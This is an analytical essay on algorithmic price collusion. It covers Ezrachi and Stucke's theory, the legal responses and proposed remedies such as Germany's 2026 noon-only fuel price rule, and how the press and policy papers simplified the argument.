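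Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the FTC, thought existing law was adequate. In a 2017 speech that Dorner quotes, she suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect competitors' confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, software may not do so either. This test works well for a supplier that competitors share, but it doesn't help with separate programs that watch public prices, because Bob could lawfully do that too.

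Most of the recent legal activity in the United States has concerned competitors that use the same supplier of pricing software. Dorner, though sceptical about self-taught programs, thought these arrangements might already justify legislation. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas Strip hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, holding that the separate licences did not in themselves restrain trade. In November 2025, the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage that would stop the company using landlords' recent confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. None of these measures prohibits separate programs from reacting to each other's public prices, the gap that most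 concerned Ezrachi and Stucke.

The European Commission is still gathering evidence. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) cites the Commission's 2025 call for tenders, *Modern pricing and risks of collusion*.

### The proposed remedies and their risks

In the note, Ezrachi and Stucke proposed testing other remedies in the "collusion incubator", which Ezrachi also described at the roundtable, before trying them on a real market. Once its simulation reproduced real prices, an authority could add a new competitor, remove one, slow down price changes or hide some information, and see whether prices stayed high. Ezrachi and Stucke admitted that real algorithms would keep changing after the authority copied them. Dorner's doubts about simulated training apply here too, since an authority would need to predict how competitors react. Gautier and colleagues preferred "regulatory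 sandboxes", in which firms try out their own algorithms under supervision and regulators can step in.

Another proposal was to hide prices from competitors but not from customers. A driver's app could announce that the driver needed petrol, and nearby stations would each send a private offer that competitors couldn't see and so couldn't match. But private offers would also make it easier to charge each driver the most they would pay, the "behavioural discrimination" that Ezrachi and Stucke had warned about elsewhere.

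They also suggested stricter merger control, recommending in 2020 that authorities look for a risk of coordination even when a merger would reduce the number of sellers from five to four. This might preserve a firm inclined to discount, but it would do nothing in an already concentrated market. Governments or consumer groups could also use algorithms to disrupt high prices or bargain for buyers. The sellers' programs might learn to anticipate these algorithms, and buyers who combined their orders could become powerful enough to distort competition themselves.

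The delay that Ezrachi also suggested at the roundtable is the remedy with the most direct recent evidence. A simple limit on price changes might stop stations from offering discounts at all, so Ezrachi and Stucke considered a version that delayed only increases. They worried that a large competitor could then undercut a station that offered a discount. The station would be unable to raise its price again and might have to cut it further. Expecting this, it might never offer the discount.

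Germany introduced a similar rule on 1 April 2026, during the energy crisis that followed the Iran war. Stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but can cut them at any time. Rengier and Preetz (2026), in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, trace the rule to one that Austria adopted 15 years earlier. The first evaluation, *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026), estimates that average petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant effect on diesel. It covers only two weeks on either side of the change, and fuel markets were unusually volatile at the time. The Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE, 2026) reports in its summary of the study that smaller chains and independent stations raised their margins more than the large chains did. A delay will not produce a price war if the smaller sellers also prefer to wait for noon.

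## How the argument was simplified and how the press retold it

Popular accounts changed Ezrachi and Stucke's argument. Some called lawful coordination a cartel. Many left out the market conditions the argument depends on, and others presented a possibility as something that was already happening.

The title of the authors' own *Harvard Business Review* article, "How Pricing Bots Could Form Cartels and Make Things More Expensive", has the first two of these faults. A reader of the title alone would expect the bots to do something illegal, but the new part of the argument was about lawful coordination without any agreement. The title also sets no limit on which things might become more expensive, though it does keep the word "could".

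The title is partly defensible. In everyday English, a cartel is any group of sellers that holds prices up, and few managers would recognise the term "tacit collusion". Ezrachi and Stucke had used "collusion" for all four scenarios since 2015, and editors often write magazine headlines. Still, "How Pricing Bots Could Raise Prices Without Forming a Cartel" would have been accurate and one word shorter.

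### The poster case as a news story

The press had been treating the two kinds of collusion as one since 2015, largely because of the Topkins case. *When Bots Collude* (Priluck, 2015) introduced the argument to readers of *The New Yorker* less than three weeks after the Department of Justice charged Topkins, and it opened with his case. Topkins had agreed on prices with his competitors, so his case was an example of the Messenger scenario, which is legally ordinary. Most of the rest of the article was about software that coordinates without an agreement.

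Priluck did explain the difference, writing that prosecutors had evidence of a "meeting of the minds" and that such evidence is often missing when computers set the prices. She covered the Uber example, the Predictable Agent and the self-taught machine, but did not mention that the market needs few sellers or similar products. She quoted no sceptic. The other academic she relied on, Salil Mehra, added to the alarm by arguing that cartels would last longer because computers catch cheating sooner. Priluck also named Donald Turner, alongside Richard Posner, as an advocate of a broader definition of collusion, although Mehra's history of the dispute puts them on opposite sides.

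Her boldest claim was that price-fixing by bots was probably more common than the lack of prosecutions suggested. She based this on the high demand for algorithms, which shows only that firms wanted the software. Her examples of algorithms going wrong, a $415 Uber ride in a snowstorm and a biology textbook priced at $1.7 million on Amazon, were not examples of sellers colluding.

A week later, Business Insider's *When Robots Collude* (2015) credited Priluck and went further, with the headline "Computers are adopting a legally questionable means to crush the competition". The passage it quoted from Ezrachi and Stucke's working paper begins more cautiously, with "Computers may limit competition". "Crush the competition" is also misleading because it suggests a firm driving its rivals out of business, whereas tacit collusion benefits all the firms involved.

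The text has the same problems. After describing computers that predict one another's behaviour, Business Insider reported that the first prosecution for "this type of collusion" had just ended, but that was the poster case, in which people had made the agreement. The article put most stress on the Autonomous Machine, stating that "sometimes, the authors find", a computer learns to collude on its own, although this scenario was hypothetical. The article mentions none of the market conditions and no critics.

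Ezrachi and Stucke encouraged the connection with Topkins, although that prosecution concerned an ordinary price-fixing agreement. In a May 2015 post on Columbia Law School's business law blog, they suggested that the Department of Justice might be using the case to warn lawyers and economists about complex pricing algorithms. An OECD paper also made the connection, describing their work on tacit collusion and then citing the Topkins prosecution as a sign that the concern was "not entirely theoretical".

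Margrethe Vestager, then the European commissioner for competition, also mentioned the poster case in a March 2017 speech on automated pricing. A response on the legal news site JD Supra states its objection in its title, *Price Setting Bots Aren't Price Fixing*. A later handbook chapter, *Artificial intelligence and competition law*, still describes the posters as the case people often refer to.

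### The Financial Times and The Economist

Lynch (2017) gave a longer and more careful account in *Policing the Digital Cartels*, written for the *Financial Times*. He too began with Topkins, whom he compared to John D. Rockefeller, and moved quickly from collusion by agreement to collusion without one. He wrote that "aspiring monopolists like Mr Topkins" would eventually not need to speak to their competitors, because computers would collude for them. But he added that most regulators saw this as a concern for the future, and that algorithms raise competition problems "only in certain circumstances".

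The circumstances he listed were about how a firm designs its software, for instance to follow competitors' prices. The structure of the market comes up only when Lynch reports Mehra's view that posters should have been a poor candidate for price fixing. Posters differ from one another, they sell infrequently, and checking everyone else's prices by hand would have taken a seller a lot of time. Mehra thought monitoring software had made the agreement workable. If he was right, software can loosen the usual conditions for an express cartel. The poster case can't show whether it can do the same for sellers who have never spoken.

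Lynch quoted a sceptic, John Salch of PROS, a Houston company that sells pricing software. Salch said that automated systems could help someone who wanted "to do bad things" do them faster, but he did not believe such strategies could last. He had an obvious interest in the question, and PROS put the article on its website. No economist in the article asks how separate programs would settle on a common high price.

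Stucke's main example in the *Financial Times* was German petrol. He cited early results suggesting that an app tracking pump prices had discouraged stations from cutting them. Lynch attributed this to "the algorithm", which let competitors match a cut at once. His explanation conflates an app that shows prices to drivers with a program that sets them. The German study in Ezrachi and Stucke's OECD note measured the effect of publishing prices, and later research on the same reform found the opposite effect.

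Two academic blogs picked up the article on the day it appeared. Crooked Timber's *Algorithmic price fixing* (2017) reproduced the petrol example and the sentence about "certain circumstances". A reader commenting on mathbabe's *Algorithmic collusion and price fixing* (2017) quoted the claim that no station had an incentive to cut prices and called it puzzling. The claim is puzzling without the market conditions, because firms in competitive markets also match one another's discounts, as Dorner pointed out, and their prices still fall.

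Lynch also retold the story of the biology textbook, with the price now above $23 million, and explained how it rose that high. The first seller's program set its price at 1.27059 times the second seller's. The second seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the first's, undercutting it by less than a fifth of one per cent. Each full round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and a little over fifty rounds would have been enough to get there from the book's usual price of about $113. Lynch called the episode an amusing anecdote and not a violation, which is fair, but leaves its relevance to an article on cartels unclear.

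*The Economist* covered the authors' work in two articles in May 2017. The headline of one, "Price-bots can collude against consumers", presents collusion only as a possibility. According to Pembroke College, the articles also discussed the "collusion incubator", a proposed remedy.

The software company SAS left out some of this caution in its 2017 post *Bots, collusion and accountability in pricing*. The post summarises the *Economist* article's opening example, the high petrol prices on the island of Martha's Vineyard. It says that price-bots watch all the island's stations and respond almost in real time, which makes petrol cost much more than on the mainland. SAS suggests that the bots learned that undercutting one another was unprofitable. But a few station owners on an island can easily watch one another's signs without software, and fuel that arrives by boat costs more anyway. SAS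 also reports that the authorities investigated suspected collusion on the island and found no evidence of it.

### Two reviewers of *Virtual Competition*

Ezrachi's co-authored 2016 book reached a wider public partly through its reviewers. The Yale economist Barry Nalebuff reviewed it for *Science* in *Priceless* (2016) and ranked the dangers. According to *Battling Algorithms* (Simanaitis, 2016), he began with Uber, whose pricing is at least out in the open. He considered it worse when a "nefarious programmer" writes code that matches every price cut and follows every increase, although an investigator could find the intention in the code. He called it "scariest of all" when a computer discovers for itself that collusion is profitable and how to achieve it.

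This ranking changes the legal argument in two places. Finding the code would not settle the legal question in the Predictable Agent scenario, because a firm that decides by itself to match its rivals' prices has made no agreement. Ezrachi and Stucke called liability for the self-taught machine unclear, but Nalebuff wrote that the authorities "would have no way to punish" it under existing laws. He also presented a possibility as fact when he wrote that firms that wanted to collude used to meet in bars and swap price sheets, and "today, they share pricing algorithms".

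Nalebuff thought it made sense that computers would discover collusion, and compared them to AlphaGo, which taught itself Go by playing against itself. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because one player's win at Go is the other's loss, so AlphaGo never had anything to gain by cooperating. Ezrachi and Stucke used the same example in their 2017 OECD note and added Libratus, a program that had beaten leading players over twenty days at poker, where one player's gain is also another's loss. They also cited a more relevant experiment by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which two programs behaved aggressively when resources were scarce but learned to cooperate in a hunting game where cooperation brought greater rewards. They said only that it would be interesting to see whether pricing programs behaved the same way.

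David Price, who reviewed the book for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, was more sceptical. His review, *The Web Taketh Away* (Price 2016), covered ordinary cartels, Uber and self-directed algorithms in two paragraphs, then gave three to price discrimination, behavioural discrimination and the power of platforms. He hedged the claim about algorithms, writing that they "might well" arrive at prices that nobody undercuts. He also quoted the authors' much less guarded prediction that "no one will be tempted" to lower prices or improve products, because others will notice and punish the attempt at once.

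Price mentioned the visibility of online prices but not the need for few sellers or similar products. He supplied the criticism himself, writing that if the big online firms had great market power, they weren't acting like it, and that Amazon had a lower net profit margin than Walmart. Without a way to tell real competition from a temporary strategy, he wrote, the argument "remains speculative". Amazon's margin is relevant to the authors' claims about platforms but hardly to those about pricing algorithms, because it doesn't show whether the separate sellers on its site, or petrol stations in a Danish town, are keeping their prices high.

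Other readers also took the book to be mainly about platforms. Powles (2017) reviewed *Virtual Competition* for *Times Higher Education* under a headline that described people as "at the mercy of digital platforms". The publisher's page for the book uses Nalebuff's remark that consumers are "outgunned" as an endorsement.

### From newspapers into policy papers

Ezrachi and Stucke cited some of this coverage as support for the argument it had reported. In the OECD note, they write that computers can rapidly detect a discount and work out how to punish it. Their source is Priluck's *New Yorker* article, which summarized their working paper and Mehra's. They also took a remark by Terrell McSweeny, an FTC commissioner, from the *Financial Times* article in which Stucke was the main expert. McSweeny had said that economic models based on human incentives might not all apply to markets run at this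 speed.

The Rotterdam petrol stations were the most widely repeated example. On 8 May 2017, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that stations there used pricing software from a2i Systems. The story, which Low (2017) reposted on his blog, mentioned the coming OECD roundtable and quoted Stucke's prediction that consumers would "in all likelihood" pay more. Three weeks later, Ezrachi and Stucke cited the story in their note for that roundtable. They called it an "anecdotal example" but thought it supported their view that competitors who share a supplier will align their prices and charge more. Ezrachi also used the stations to illustrate "Digitalised Collusion" in slides published by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics.

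The newspaper's findings were less definite. The stations' prices sometimes moved together within a few hours, but they went down as well as up, often falling early in the morning and rising towards the end of the day. The reporter thought the software might be picking up the same changes in demand. Ezrachi and Stucke quote the head of a2i Systems, who gave another explanation for higher margins, saying that the software earns more from "people who don't care" and gives some of it back to people who do. That would be price discrimination, which a single station could practise without its competitors' help.

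Ezrachi gave evidence to a House of Lords committee in October 2015. In its 2016 report, *Online Platforms and the Digital Single Market*, the committee listed "new forms of collusion" among the possible abuses by online platforms, noting that some of these abuses were hypothetical. Lynch quoted the phrase in the *Financial Times* without that qualification, as did Ezrachi and Stucke in their OECD note. Lynch also wrote that the committee wanted research on how algorithms affect competition, but the committee had asked about their effect on "the accountability of online platforms".

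In the same note, Ezrachi and Stucke say that "most policymakers" recognise that pricing algorithms may make price fixing more frequent and harder to detect. Their only source is a speech McSweeny had given nine days earlier at Ezrachi's research centre in Oxford. They could have cited stronger support from the European Commission, which had just concluded, after its inquiry into online retail, that price-monitoring software may strengthen both tacit and explicit collusion.

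### Was the debate sensational?

By the summer of 2017, some people in the field were tired of the discussion. Capobianco and Gonzaga (2017), in *Algorithms and Competition*, reported that certain commentators, whom they did not name, considered it "sensational" and no more serious than stories about machines taking control of humans. That May, the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel had published a post titled "Here's why algorithms are NOT (really) a thing", and Maureen Ohlhausen of the FTC had called the discussion "a bit alarmist".

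Ezrachi and Stucke answered in a section of their OECD note headed "Scaremongers and science fiction". They accused unnamed technology companies of paying lawyers, lobbyists and academics to make the problem look futuristic. They wrote that their own account "simply describes the current state of technology". Firms were already using pricing algorithms, some to avoid price wars, and most of these programs did not yet involve neural networks. They also thought Ohlhausen's calm would be easier to understand if American markets were not becoming more concentrated.

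This is a good answer to anyone who doubted that the software existed, but a weaker one to doubts about what it does, because a firm can use a pricing algorithm every day without colluding. When Ezrachi and Stucke discussed programs that teach themselves, they returned to the future tense, writing that the algorithm "will identify the dominant strategy on its own".

Capobianco and Gonzaga, who worked at the OECD, took a middle position. They thought it was an exaggeration to say that algorithms would change everything about competition, but unwise to ignore the signs that markets were changing. They also warned against assuming that algorithms always help firms make illegal agreements, a confusion also found in the 2016 title.

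Capobianco and Gonzaga's theoretical argument is a partial defence of those who left out the number of sellers. Suppose ten sellers share a profit of €100 an hour, and one that undercuts the others takes all of it until they respond, after which nobody earns anything. If the others take an hour to respond, the cheat makes €100, as much as it would have earned in ten hours at the high price. If they take one second, it makes less than three cents, as much as it would have earned in ten seconds. High prices can therefore hold with any number of sellers if the response is fast enough. But Capobianco and Gonzaga did not conclude that they will, because in a market with many firms, each would rather stay out and benefit while the others raise their prices.

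### Influence on officials

The best case for simplifying is that officials started to look at the problem early. When the House of Lords committee reported, the study of pricing software at German petrol stations and the simulations by Emilio Calvano's group did not yet exist. Officials might have taken years to notice an argument that included every condition. In *Algorithmic Collusion: A Real Problem for Competition Policy*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) pointed to an FTC hearing in November 2018, papers by the Canadian and British competition authorities and a 2019 report for the European Commission.

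Judging by the dates, though, the popular versions deserve little of the credit. The Lords report appeared in April 2016, and the joint report by the French and German competition authorities, which cites the 2015 working paper, followed in May. Both came out before the *Harvard Business Review* article and the book. Only the 2015 press coverage was early enough to have helped. The influence that can be documented came through the academic paper, the evidence to Parliament and private meetings, such as the briefings that, according to Lynch, the authors gave officials in Washington and Brussels in late 2016.

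The University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collusion* makes the broader claim that the working paper had "a significant impact on the law and policy debate", and lists the two official reports, a prize and the articles in *The New Yorker* and Business Insider. Ezrachi's University of Oxford profile names dozens of outlets that have featured his work, from the BBC to CMS Wire. Such lists measure attention. *Policing price bots* (2018), a draft academic paper, gives a more independent judgement, calling Ezrachi and Stucke the "most influential" of the authors who doubt that current rules can deal with pricing robots. This describes their influence on other scholars, not on officials.

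The clearest trace of influence on an official body is in the wording of the House of Lords committee's report. Ezrachi and Stucke wrote in their evidence to the committee that the abuses they described "raise challenging questions as to the adequacy of the current enforcement approach". The committee concluded that such abuses "raise questions as to the adequacy of current approaches to competition enforcement".

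Ezrachi himself had put the point cautiously. In the transcript of his appearance, the House of Lords' *Online platforms and the EU digital single market* (2015), he lists algorithms that dampen competition fourth among five difficulties. He asked whether there was "perhaps slightly less competition" online than people think, and told the committee he did not want to paint a very dark picture. The committee took up his question but not his doubts about the law. A few pages after warning of new forms of collusion, it described competition law as "uniquely well-suited" to dealing with abuses in these markets.
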